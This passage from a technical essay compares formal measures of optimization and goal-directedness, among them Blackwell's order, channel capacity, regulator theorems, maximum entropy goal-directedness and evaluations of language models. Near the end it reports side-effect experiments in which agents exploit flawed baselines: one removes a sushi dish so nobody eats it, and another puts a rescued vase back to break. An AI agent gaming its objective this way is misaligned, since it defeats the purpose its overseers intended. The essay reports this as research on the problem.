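*On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) studies the same order in communication engineering. An engineer has designed a good decoder for one channel and wants to know which other channels it will work well with. Nasser calls a channel *input-degraded* from another if randomizing the other's inputs can reproduce it. If we treat inputs as actions, this means the stronger system can imitate each of the weaker system's actions by randomizing among its own. Nasser proves that this is equivalent to the stronger system's attainable set containing the weaker system's. It is also equivalent to the stronger system doing at least as well in every game where a player sees a symbol, chooses an input, and receives a payoff that depends on the symbol and the output.

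For sensors, the randomness therefore comes after the signal, while for levers it comes before the action. *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels* (2017), also by Nasser, examines an older order of Claude Shannon's that allows randomness at both ends. This makes sense for sending messages, but it treats outcomes as interchangeable, so a lever that can guarantee either of two good outcomes would tie with one that can guarantee either of two disasters. To compare systems by how well they can serve goals, we have to allow randomness only at the action end, so that one outcome can't be substituted for another.

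Inclusion can be very demanding. A system with only one policy has a single distribution in its attainable set, and only a system that can produce that distribution ranks at least as high. A1 and A2 are incomparable if each can do only what the earlier table shows. Even a machine that always brings about the best outcome is incomparable with one that always brings about the worst, because some utility function favors the worst outcome.

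### Two outcomes for certain or three with errors

There are three possible outcomes and two new systems, X and Y. X can guarantee whichever of outcomes 1 and 2 it aims at, but can't produce outcome 3. Y can aim at any of the three and hits its target with probability 0.8, landing on each of the other two with probability 0.1.

X's attainable set contains every distribution that gives outcome 3 a probability of zero. Y's contains every distribution that gives each outcome a probability of at least 0.1. The sets don't overlap, so neither contains the other. An agent that only wants outcome 1 succeeds every time with X and 80 percent of the time with Y. An agent that only wants outcome 3 always fails with X and succeeds 80 percent of the time with Y.

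Goals that value more than one outcome can also favor either system. Suppose outcome 1 is worth 1, outcome 2 is worth 0 and outcome 3 is worth *c*. X can achieve an expected utility of 1 by guaranteeing outcome 1. Y can achieve 0.1 + 0.8*c* by aiming at outcome 3, which is more than 1 when *c* is greater than 1.125.

*Channel capacity* would rank X and Y by a single number, the largest amount of information, in bits per use, that the outcome can carry about the action. X has a capacity of 1 bit, because the outcome reveals which of two actions it took. Y's capacity is log₂ 3 minus the entropy of its errors, which is 1.585 − 0.922 ≈ 0.66 bits, so X ranks higher.

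If Y hit its target 90 percent of the time and split its misses evenly, its capacity would rise to 1.02 bits, exceeding X's. But Y still couldn't guarantee any outcome, and X still couldn't produce outcome 3, so the attainable sets would remain incomparable. Capacity measures how many messages a system could send by its choice of outcome. It is a reasonable summary of the system's range of control, but it gives no special weight to the outcomes anyone wants.

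The order does rank some imperfect systems. Suppose a third system, Z, also aims at any of the three outcomes but hits its target only 70 percent of the time, landing on each of the others 15 percent of the time. Y can imitate Z by aiming at the intended target six times in seven and at each of the others one time in fourteen. Y is therefore at least as good as Z for every goal, and it also has a higher capacity. Capacity never reverses a ranking by inclusion, because randomizing a channel's inputs can't increase the information it carries.

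### Sensors and levers in a shared world

Most systems both sense the world and act on it, and the result of an action depends on the state of the world. *Natural Abstraction* extends Blackwell's theorem to this setting. The system receives a signal about the state and uses it to choose an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the outcomes. Utility depends only on the outcome, so different combinations of state and action can count as the same result.

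As in Blackwell's theorem, one signal is at least as valuable as another for every utility function over outcomes exactly when its attainable set contains the other's. But the second signal no longer has to be a garbling of the first, because two signals can help bring about the same outcomes in unrelated ways.

The post constructs a world in which this happens. Its 20 equally likely states form a grid of four rows and five columns. Every action names a target outcome and guesses either the row or the column. If the guess is right, the target outcome occurs, except that correct row guesses fail 1 percent of the time. If the guess is wrong, nothing happens.

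A sensor that reports the column lets the agent bring about any target with certainty, while one that reports the row lets it do so only 99 percent of the time. The column sensor is therefore at least as good for every utility function over the outcomes. Yet the column contains no information about the row, so no garbling can turn one reading into the other.

Comparisons are harder in practice without the garbling test. The test requires finding one table of probabilities that turns the first signal into the second, which is a standard linear programming problem. In a shared world, we must instead find a matching policy based on the first signal for every policy based on the second, and the matches may have nothing in common. We only need to check policies that don't randomize, but ten actions and twenty readings already give 10²⁰ of them.

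### Regulators

The garbling test still works in a narrower case, where utility depends only on the agent's action and the system the agent is trying to regulate. Other facts about the world matter only as evidence about that system. Suppose the payoff in a card game depends on the player's bet and the color of a card. One sensor reports the card's suit, and another reports its color and rank. Blackwell's original order can't compare them, because neither report determines the other. In the narrower case they tie, because both reveal the color.

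*Natural Abstraction* shows how to carry out the test in general, by replacing the channel from complete states of the world to readings with the channel from states of the regulated system to readings. One signal is at least as valuable as another for every utility function of this kind exactly when garbling can turn the first signal's channel into the second's. This is Blackwell's order applied to a smaller set of states.

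The extension also connects the order to the *good regulator theorem*, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970 under a title claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that they proved only that an optimal regulator without needless randomness behaves as if it first works out the state of the system and then acts. It need not do this internally.

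In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator receives information in two stages and must store a summary of the first before learning which decision problem it will face. If the possible problems are varied enough, the smallest summary that always allows optimal decisions must distinguish any two observations that imply different probabilities for the system's states. In Blackwell's order, this summary is the smallest signal that ranks at least as high as every other. *Natural Abstraction* disagrees with Wentworth about what the summary contains. It can be an arbitrary label, as long as the rest of the regulator can interpret it, so the probabilities may be built into the regulator as a whole rather than the summary.

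The two tests can also disagree outside the shared world. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, characterize the orders on signals that can be described both by value and by added information. If agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, no order that ranks strictly more pairs than Blackwell's has both descriptions. Lehmann's order, for example, ranks more pairs but does not have both. Ranking more sensors by considering fewer decision problems may therefore require giving up a garbling test.

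### System on, system off

Relative majorization, introduced earlier, is a special case of Blackwell's order that treats the outcome itself as a signal. The state of the world is now whether the system was on or off, and an observer tries to infer this from the outcome. The channel's two rows are the achieved distribution for "on" and the default distribution for "off".

Suppose two systems have the same default. The first ranks at least as high as the second in Blackwell's order if a single garbling turns both of its rows into the second's. The default is shared, so the garbling must leave it unchanged and turn the first system's achieved distribution into the second's. Relative majorization requires a scrambling of outcomes with these two properties, so the two orders are the same.

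The curve for relative majorization also describes the best tests for whether the system was on. A test is a set of outcomes after which the observer says "on". Its false-alarm rate is the set's default probability, and its detection rate is the set's achieved probability. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, the best tests add outcomes in the same order as the curve does.

The curve therefore shows the trade-off between false alarms and detection. An observer who considers "on" and "off" equally likely can guess which is true correctly 75 percent of the time with A1 and 87 percent of the time with A2. A2 ranks higher because its effect is easier to detect, whatever the observer thinks of the outcomes. The same construction works for more than two inputs, such as different instructions to the system.

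The same two rows can describe a lever with an on-off switch. The attainable set then contains the default, the achieved distribution and all mixtures of the two. A1 and A2 are incomparable under this reading, because neither can produce the other's achieved distribution by randomizing its switch. A2 ranks higher when garbling takes place after the outcome, because garbling can then replace one outcome with another, which randomizing the switch can't do.

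### How much a bit of sensing can buy

Adding a sensor can only enlarge a system's attainable set, since the system is free to ignore the readings. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, give a limit on how much this can help a system reduce the entropy of outcomes. The world starts in a random state *X*, a controller takes an action *A*, and the world ends in an outcome *Y*. A *blind* policy chooses its action independently of the state, while a *sighted* policy uses information about it. The bound is

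H(*X*) − H(*Y*) ≤ largest reduction possible with a blind policy + I(*X*; *A*)

H is entropy, and I(*X*; *A*) is the mutual information between the state and the action. Each bit of information about the state therefore allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond the blind maximum.

In the simplest example, the world is a single bit that starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. No blind policy reduces the entropy, because a random bit is still random after a flip. A controller that sees the bit can flip it only when it is 1, so that the result is always 0. This controller uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, which is the limit.

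Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explain the bound by treating a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones. Consider only the runs in which the controller takes a particular action. Within this group it does the same thing in every state, as a blind policy would, so it can't reduce entropy by more than the blind maximum. Averaging over the actions gives

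H(*X*|*A*) − H(*Y*|*A*) ≤ largest reduction possible with a blind policy

where H(*X*|*A*) is the average entropy of the state once the action is known. This is smaller than H(*X*) by exactly I(*X*; *A*). H(*Y*|*A*) can't be larger than H(*Y*), because knowing the action never increases uncertainty on average. Substituting these two facts gives the bound. The blind maximum has to cover all starting distributions, because the states that lead to a particular action may have a very different distribution from the original one.

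*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a December 2025 guide to the theorem, compares blind policies to earplugs and sighted ones to noise-cancelling headphones, which have to detect a sound before they can cancel it. It also works through a game in which a computer picks a random five-bit string and the player enters one too. If the strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs its original string. The player tries to minimize the entropy of the output.

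The best blind policy is to enter any fixed string other than 00000, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to about 4.94. A player who sees the first bit can lower it to about 4.85, less than a tenth of a bit below the blind policy, because the guess is still usually wrong. A player who sees the whole string can match it every time and reduce the entropy to zero.

The bound is fairly loose in this game. If the computer's string were equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, a player who always entered 11111 would remove 1 bit of entropy without seeing anything, and no blind policy can do better from any starting distribution. The bound therefore implies that a player who removes all 5 bits has at least 4 bits of information about the string, when the player actually has 5. The player who sees one bit removes only about 0.15 bits, so the bound doesn't show that this player sees anything.

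*Proof Explained*, the sequel to the guide, presents the result as a *selection theorem*, meaning that a system selected for good enough performance must have a certain property, in this case information about the environment. But the argument covers only one step of control. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the multi-step version as very weak, because it leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action, and some policies may violate it.

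Like majorization, the bound concerns only how concentrated the outcomes are, regardless of which ones they are.

### Capacity and use

Having information doesn't guarantee good results. In the string game, a player could see all five bits and enter the opposite of each one. The player's action would carry 5 bits of information about the computer's string, but the strings would never match, so the action would remove no entropy from the output. This is worse than the best blind policy.

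This player has the same attainable set as one who matches the string every time, so comparing attainable sets ranks them equally. The main objection to using Blackwell's order to measure steering is that it ranks systems by what they could do and ignores what they do. A chess grandmaster who resigns every game on the first move still ranks above a beginner who is trying to win, if the grandmaster could do anything the beginner can.

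Ignoring use is sometimes appropriate. A person choosing a tool wants to know what it can do, whether or not it is in use now. So does an observer who doesn't know a system's goals or expects them to change. *Natural Abstraction* connects this to power by having an agent first choose a signal and then a policy. An agent that picks a signal with a larger attainable set keeps more options open, which is useful for many different goals. But having power is different from exercising it, and an observer who wants to know how strongly a system is steering now needs a measure of the power it exercises.

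The objection is harder to avoid when it is unclear what a system could do. Suppose A1 and A2 are two programs running on identical robots. If "could" covers every program the robot can run, the attainable sets are identical and the systems tie, because this compares the robots rather than the programs. If each program is a fixed part of its system, each attainable set contains only one distribution and the systems are incomparable. A1 is then incomparable even with the default, although it first-order dominates the default.

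## Do these orders detect a goal or only predictable outcomes?

Comparing attainable sets ignores what a system actually does. Majorization and first-order dominance take this into account, but neither can be used to distinguish a goal from a predictable outcome. If a coin always lands heads, its distribution majorizes every other distribution over heads and tails, and if heads is the better outcome, it also first-order dominates them. A person who wanted heads and had perfect control over a fair coin would produce the same distribution, so both orders rank the two equally.

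Yudkowsky discusses a coin that always lands heads in *Measuring Optimization Power*. There is no need to say that the coin wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" already predicts its behavior. He thinks attributing a goal to a system is worthwhile only if stating the goal and the system's power shortens the full description of what happens. If the goal is unknown, an observer must use some of the evidence to infer it, and only the remaining evidence can support the claim that the system has a goal.

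*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a forum post, discusses regulators that minimize the entropy of an outcome. Entropy, like majorization, doesn't depend on which results occur, and a commenter raised a related objection on those grounds. The reply was that reducing entropy is often necessary for achieving a goal, but not sufficient. A thermostat could average 25 °C by making every temperature from −25 to 75 equally likely, but a better one would keep the room close to 25. This is a fair defense of concentration as one ingredient of success, but it doesn't help with the coin, which has only that ingredient.

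### Averaging over every goal

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal might try testing its results against all the possible ones. Take a list of utility values, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0, and assign them to the four outcomes in every possible order. There are 24 assignments, and each outcome receives each value in six of them, so its average value is 1.5. Any fixed distribution therefore has an average expected utility of

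sum over all outcomes *x* of (probability of *x*) × 1.5 = 1.5

A1, A2 and the default all score 1.5. By the same argument, all fixed distributions tie for any list of values when every assignment counts equally. Majorization avoids this tie only by evaluating each system on the goal it scores highest on.

An observer could break the tie by giving some assignments more weight than others, but a weighted average of utility functions is itself a utility function, so the observer would in effect have chosen a single goal.

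The tie holds only if the distribution stays the same when the goal changes. Suppose someone can tell a system which assignment to aim for. If it always reaches the outcome worth 3, it averages 3 across all assignments. If it reaches that outcome 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time, it averages 2.4. Any average above 1.5 shows that the system's results change with the goal, which a record of a single distribution can't show.

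### Pushing a system off course

Yudkowsky suggests that talking about optimization is useful when an observer disturbs a system and can no longer predict its next steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) develops a similar idea. It describes an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. For example, if a program finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess, and someone changes the guess halfway through, the program still ends up near 1.414.

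This account distinguishes two coins that every comparison of outcome distributions treats as identical. A two-headed coin shows heads in every resting position, so its set of target positions is no smaller than the set of positions it could start from. A coin with a heavy weight on one side might turn itself over when someone places it tails up. If it does, it moves from a larger set of positions into a smaller one, like a ball rolling into a valley, so it counts as an optimizing system.

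But few people would say the weighted coin has a goal. Flint also considers whether a small change to a system would make it head just as reliably for a different target. A robot with its destination stored in memory passes this test easily. The weighted coin has no comparable setting, although someone could rebuild it with the weight on the other side.

### A thermostat, a stuck heater and a cellar

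Both tests can be expressed as channels, one giving the probability of each outcome for each disturbance and the other for each instruction. A system that regulates well cancels the effect of the disturbance, so the outcome carries little information about the disturbance. When a system is easy to steer, the outcome carries a lot of information about the instruction.

In this example, three rooms each have a dial that someone can set to 18 or 22 °C. In the first room, the dial sets a working thermostat. The second has a heater stuck at a fixed power, and the third is a cellar that stays at nearly the same temperature whatever the weather. The dials in these two rooms aren't connected to anything. Each room is always at 18, 22 or 26 °C. The table gives the most likely temperature, which has a probability of 0.9. The other two temperatures have a probability of 0.05 each.

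| | Dial at 22, cold day | Dial at 22, mild day | Dial at 18, cold day | Dial at 18, mild day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 22 | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Stuck heater | 22 | 26 | 22 | 26 |
| Cellar | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

An observer who visits only on cold days with the dial at 22 sees the same distribution of temperatures in all three rooms, so majorization and first-order dominance rank the rooms equally.

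Suppose cold and mild days are equally common and the dial stays at 22. The heater's room is at 18, 22 and 26 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475, while the other two rooms are unaffected. The thermostat majorizes the heater. It also first-order dominates the heater if 22 is ranked best, whichever of 18 and 26 is ranked second. But the thermostat still ties with the cellar.

Majorization is less informative when the dial setting varies too. If both settings are equally common, the thermostat's probabilities are 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, which are the heater's probabilities in a different order. Majorization therefore ranks the two equally and the cellar above both. The thermostat ranks below the cellar because following the dial spreads its results over two temperatures.

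The channels keep the conditions separate instead of pooling them. The temperature in the heater's room carries 0.67 bits of information about the weather when the dial is fixed and each kind of weather is equally common. The temperature in the thermostat's room carries 0.67 bits about the dial when each setting is equally common. In both cases, the temperature in the other rooms carries no such information.

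| Comparison | Thermostat and heater | Thermostat and cellar |
|---|---|---|
| Majorization, cold days, dial at 22 | Tie | Tie |
| Majorization, mixed weather, dial at 22 | Thermostat ahead | Tie |
| Majorization, mixed weather, mixed dial | Tie | Cellar ahead |
| Attainable sets, mixed weather | Incomparable | Thermostat ahead |
| Outcome as a signal of the weather | Heater reveals more | Tie |
| Outcome as a signal of the dial | Thermostat reveals more | Thermostat reveals more |

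The fourth row treats the dial as the action. Someone with the thermostat can match the cellar by leaving the dial at 22, but can't make the room 26 degrees nearly half the time, as the stuck heater does, so someone who likes hot rooms may prefer the heater. The last two rows use Blackwell's order on signals. A low rank for the weather suggests good regulation, while a high rank for the dial suggests steerability.

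Even the dial test doesn't show that a system does what people ask. If someone swapped the 18 and 22 labels on the thermostat's dial, the room would go to 18 when the dial was set to 22, and vice versa. The temperature would still carry 0.67 bits about the setting, and the attainable set would be the same. To catch the error, an observer has to compare each instruction with its result.

*Empowerment* is a related measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry into the later state of its environment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates it for language models from text records of their behavior. Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence its surroundings, whereas the dial test measures how much influence someone else has through the agent.

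### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. The paper proposes a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), that measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random.

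A utility function doesn't predict behavior by itself, because systems can pursue the same goal with different degrees of skill. For each expected utility that is possible in the environment, the observer takes the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family of model policies, from random choice to perfect play, that assume nothing about the system beyond the goal and a level of success. MEG is the score of whichever model predicts the system best:

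MEG = maximum over model policies of the average of log (model's probability of the decision ÷ probability under random choice)

If there are several decisions, their logarithms are added together before averaging over the system's behavior.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose it moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model assigns that move a probability of 80 percent, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, or exactly 1 bit.

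A mouse that always moves left is as predictable as the coin, but it scores zero for wanting cheese. It finds the cheese half the time, so any model in which the mouse tends to favor or avoid the cheese's side predicts worse than random guessing. The cheese has to change position to distinguish this mouse from the cheese-seeking one, because the two would behave identically if the cheese were always on the left.

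A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese explains its behavior just as well. For observers who want to distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than random choice.

Garrabrant's score is the smallest disturbance of the default that achieves a given expected utility. For a single decision, MEG equals this score with actions in place of outcomes and random choice as the default. This is because MEG is the KL divergence between its best model of the system and random choice, and that model has the same expected utility as the system. With the goal held fixed, MEG ranks all better-than-random policies by their expected utility.

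If the goal is unknown, the observer chooses some *target variables* that the system might care about and takes the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. For the mouse, the observer only needs to check three goals: getting the cheese, avoiding it and not caring. This resembles reading majorization as judging a system by whichever goal makes it look best, but here the chosen utility function must explain how the system's decisions vary with the circumstances.

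That advantage disappears when nothing varies. Suppose A1 and A2 choose among the four outcomes without observing anything, and the target is the outcome they choose. We can find a utility function that fits each system's probabilities as closely as we like, so their scores equal their KL divergences from the even default, 1.00 and 1.92 bits. The coin likewise gets the maximum score for the goal of landing heads. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy looks maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. They avoid this problem by choosing targets that exclude those actions, such as the state of the environment.

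### Testing the score on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. On 30 percent of moves, wind pushes it one square closer to the cliff. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, and loses 10 for each cliff square and 1 for every other square.

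In one experiment, the agent took random actions a fixed share of the time. As that share rose from 10 to 90 percent, its score fell from 2.4 to nearly zero for the stated goal and from 26.1 to 0.09 for the best-fitting goal. In the other, the agent played optimally while the goal grew from one square to four.

| Number of goal squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG for the stated goal | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
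| MEG for the best-fitting goal found | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

The score in the first row drops, except for a slight rise with the fourth square. MacDermott and colleagues explain the drop by noting that success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. The score in the second row stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, which fits a narrower goal than the stated one.

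With one goal square, the best-fitting goal the search found scores lower than the stated goal, which shouldn't happen if the search covers every goal. The search adjusts a neural network step by step and can miss the best answer, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

These experiments are small, and computing MEG may be impractical in large environments. It also requires running other policies in the environment, so a record of past behavior isn't enough. Two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if a different first move leads them to different parts of the environment. A low score may only mean that the observer left out the variable the system's goal depends on.

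That last problem affects systems that follow instructions. A utility function of temperature alone can't explain why the thermostat sometimes heats the room to 22 and sometimes keeps it at 18, but one that also depends on the dial can. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction among the target variables.

### Critics and successors

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections use odd cases, such as a mouse in a maze without cheese. Every policy is equally good at getting cheese there, so random wandering is optimal. MEG gives every policy a score of zero because the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal.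 But MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, and a maze without cheese provides none.

The objection about how precisely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. An observer can rule out some of these possibilities by replacing the cheese with something else and seeing what happens, but can't identify the goal completely because there is always a more specific one to consider.

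Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures such as MEG confuse having a goal with being good at achieving it. They define goal-directedness as the share of its capabilities that a system actually uses:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

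In one task, a language model tries to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choice would give a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16.5 cm. It scores 0.75 because it gained 1.5 of the possible 2 cm over random choice. A system that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

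For a given task and level of capability, this is the linear rescaling of expected utility required by the six conditions for an optimization score given earlier. Everitt and colleagues add an estimate of what the system could have done, which they get by testing each skill separately and simulating how well a system with those skills would do on the whole task. In some tasks they also replaced 20 percent of the model's actions with random ones, which tests whether it recovers from disturbances.

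The experiment tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the experiment shows that a model can have a skill without fully using it.

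*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines behaviour and also searches the model for internal representations relevant to its goal. This could distinguish systems that have behaved alike in every test so far, if the observer can recognize a goal in the model's internals. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, treats a precise definition of goals and beliefs as an open problem.

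### What successful regulation reveals

Recent versions of the good regulator theorem try to infer from a system's success that it has a model of its environment. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having such a model. Their result covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps.

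The observer first chooses a *good set*, which contains the acceptable combinations of agent and environment states. For a thermostat, it might contain every combination in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a nonempty subset that the combined system never leaves once inside.

The observer can also build the model from this region. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can occur with it in the region and treats the list as the agent's belief. For example, if the thermostat's heater is on within the region only when the room is between 19 and 22 °C, the observer can interpret "on" as a belief that the temperature is in that range. Because the system never leaves the region, a correct belief stays correct after each action and sensor reading. Virgo and colleagues also show the converse, so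 successful regulation and this kind of interpretation are equivalent.

The model can be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, but its internal state never changes, so the observer attributes to it a single fixed belief. The cellar is similar. The interpretation is much richer for a detective who gradually eliminates suspects, because the detective's beliefs change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues expect a meaningful distinction between such cases to depend on how closely the agent's states and its environment interact, but they leave this question for later work.

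The theorem can't reveal a system's goal, because the observer supplies the goal by choosing the good set. Another observer could choose a different set and attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) compares what happens with a regulator on and off. It measures the difference in *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. If the data take 1,000 bits to describe with the regulator off and 100 with it on, the difference is 900 bits. No program can compute this complexity exactly, so in practice an observer would use the size of a compressed file.

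Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it very likely that the regulator contains information about the world it regulates. The main theorem considers a particular world *W* and regulator *R* as an explanation of the data, and gives shorter explanations a higher probability. It then bounds that probability:

probability of (*W*, *R*) ≤ constant × 2^(shared information − gap)

Each bit by which the shared information falls short of the gap halves the bound.

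This conclusion is too strong. Suppose a machine plays 1,000 bits of random noise unless someone holds down its mute button, and the regulator only holds down the button. The gap is nearly 1,000 bits, but the regulator contains almost no information about the noise. The bound is therefore tiny for this explanation and far higher for one in which the regulator contains full information about the noise, but only because the bound leaves out a factor that penalizes complicated regulators. A regulator can't share more information with the world than it contains, so each extra bit of shared information requires at least one more bit in the regulator. With the missing factor restored, the bound is about equally tiny for both explanations, so it gives no reason to prefer the one in which the regulator contains information about the noise.

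Ruffini recognizes part of the problem, noting that a simple result in a single run doesn't prove that the regulator and the world share information. Comparing results with the regulator on and off still gives useful evidence that it makes a difference. But the comparison depends only on how simple the result is, so silence and an endlessly repeated note would count almost equally. Ruffini also claims only that the regulator acts *as if* it were minimizing complexity, not that it contains a mechanism for doing so.

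Observers can infer more from a system that succeeds at many different goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that such a system's choices reveal approximate probabilities for the results of its actions. In the proof, an agent will try an action *n* times and must bet on whether a certain result will occur at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The observer repeats the bet for every *k* from 0 to *n* and estimates the result's probability from the *k* at which the agent switches.

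Suppose the action produces the result 30 percent of the time, and the agent will try it 100 times. An agent that always makes the better bet chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* from 0 to 29, and "at most *k*" from 30 upward. Nayebi's formula subtracts one half from the number of "more than" bets and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 29.5 percent. The agent may choose at random or make some mistakes, as long as its average loss across the bets is small.

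With only one try, we can learn little more from the bets than whether the result is more likely than not, and an agent can often do well by always choosing the same action. When bets cover more tries, the agent has to make finer distinctions, so the estimate improves as *n* grows.

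## Does the verdict depend on the default and on how outcomes are listed?

Before looking at the results, an observer has to choose a default and a list of outcomes. Either choice can change which system ranks higher.

### Choosing the default

Suppose one system produces two outcomes with probabilities (0.7, 0.3), and another produces them with probabilities (0.4, 0.6). If the default is (0.5, 0.5), relative majorization ranks the first system higher because its probabilities are more uneven. But if the default is (0.7, 0.3), the first system has changed nothing, and the second ranks higher. The first ranks higher when the default probability of outcome 1 is below about 0.54, the second ranks higher when it is above about 0.57, and the two are incomparable in between.

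The choice of default can reverse the ranking of any two different distributions. Gottwald and Braun prove that the default always has the lowest rank, so an observer can put any system at the bottom by using that system's distribution as the default. A2's lead over A1, for example, depends on the even default. If the second outcome happened 98.5 percent of the time by default and the others 0.5 percent each, A1 would rank higher, because A2 would produce almost exactly what happens anyway.

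First-order dominance compares two systems without a default. If outcome 1 is better, (0.7, 0.3) dominates (0.4, 0.6) whatever would have happened otherwise. The observer still needs a default to tell whether either system helped. If the default is (0.9, 0.1), both made things worse.

The simplest default treats all listed outcomes as equally likely, which makes the score depend on how many are listed. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of searching for a short program that reproduces the human genome. Searching all programs smaller than 10 gigabytes is probably no harder than searching those smaller than 1 gigabyte, yet the larger list adds about 72 billion bits to the score. Every successful search gains the same amount, so the comparison between two searchers doesn't change, but the score is useless as a measure of difficulty.

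Another possible default is what would happen if the system did nothing. Research on preventing side effects from AI agents uses a similar baseline, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three. The first is the starting state. In one simulated environment, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person. An agent penalized for any irreversible change from the starting state takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it.

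The second baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, which removes the incentive to interfere with the sushi. But in another environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase keeps counting as a deviation, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, so the rescue counts as a deviation only once. Krakovna and colleagues prefer this baseline, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses it.

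The verdict on steering also depends on which of these baselines is used. Suppose a robot saved the vase yesterday and is standing idle today. It is still making a difference compared with never having acted, but not compared with skipping its latest action. An observer might reasonably want to know either its total effect or what it is doing now.

A third option is to compare the system with a reference agent, such as a standard chess program. The observer can run this agent and record the results, without having to imagine what would happen if the system were absent. But the comparison only shows how the system differs from that particular agent. Yudkowsky suggests in *Measuring Optimization Power* that people informally use themselves as the reference. They give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, which he thinks is one reason people said that machines still weren't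 intelligent.

### How narrow is a target?

Flint's account of optimizing systems, described earlier, requires the target configurations to be a small part of the possible ones. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a forum post, questions what "small" means. No standard measure of size works for every system, so probability seems the natural choice. But an observer who believes an optimizer is present expects it to reach the target configurations, so they are no longer improbable.

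A commenter suggested using the target's probability when no agent is present. The reply was that this probability can be hard to define in a principled way. Defining it is easier if the observer is unsure whether an optimizer is present, because the observer's beliefs already include what would happen without one.

A similar argument took place in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. One commenter objected that, on a measure like Yudkowsky's, learning more about how an agent works should make its results objectively less optimized. Altair replied that the measure is how surprising the results would be if there were no optimizer, and that this doesn't change when we know there is one. The commenter answered that to someone who knew everything, nothing would ever be an optimizer. Altair then distinguished measuring how much optimization is happening from defining what optimization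 is. Even with that distinction, the observer still has to work out the default, and another commenter thought that finding it was basically the whole problem. We already have to know a good deal about what makes it hard to get a taco to say that one is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley.

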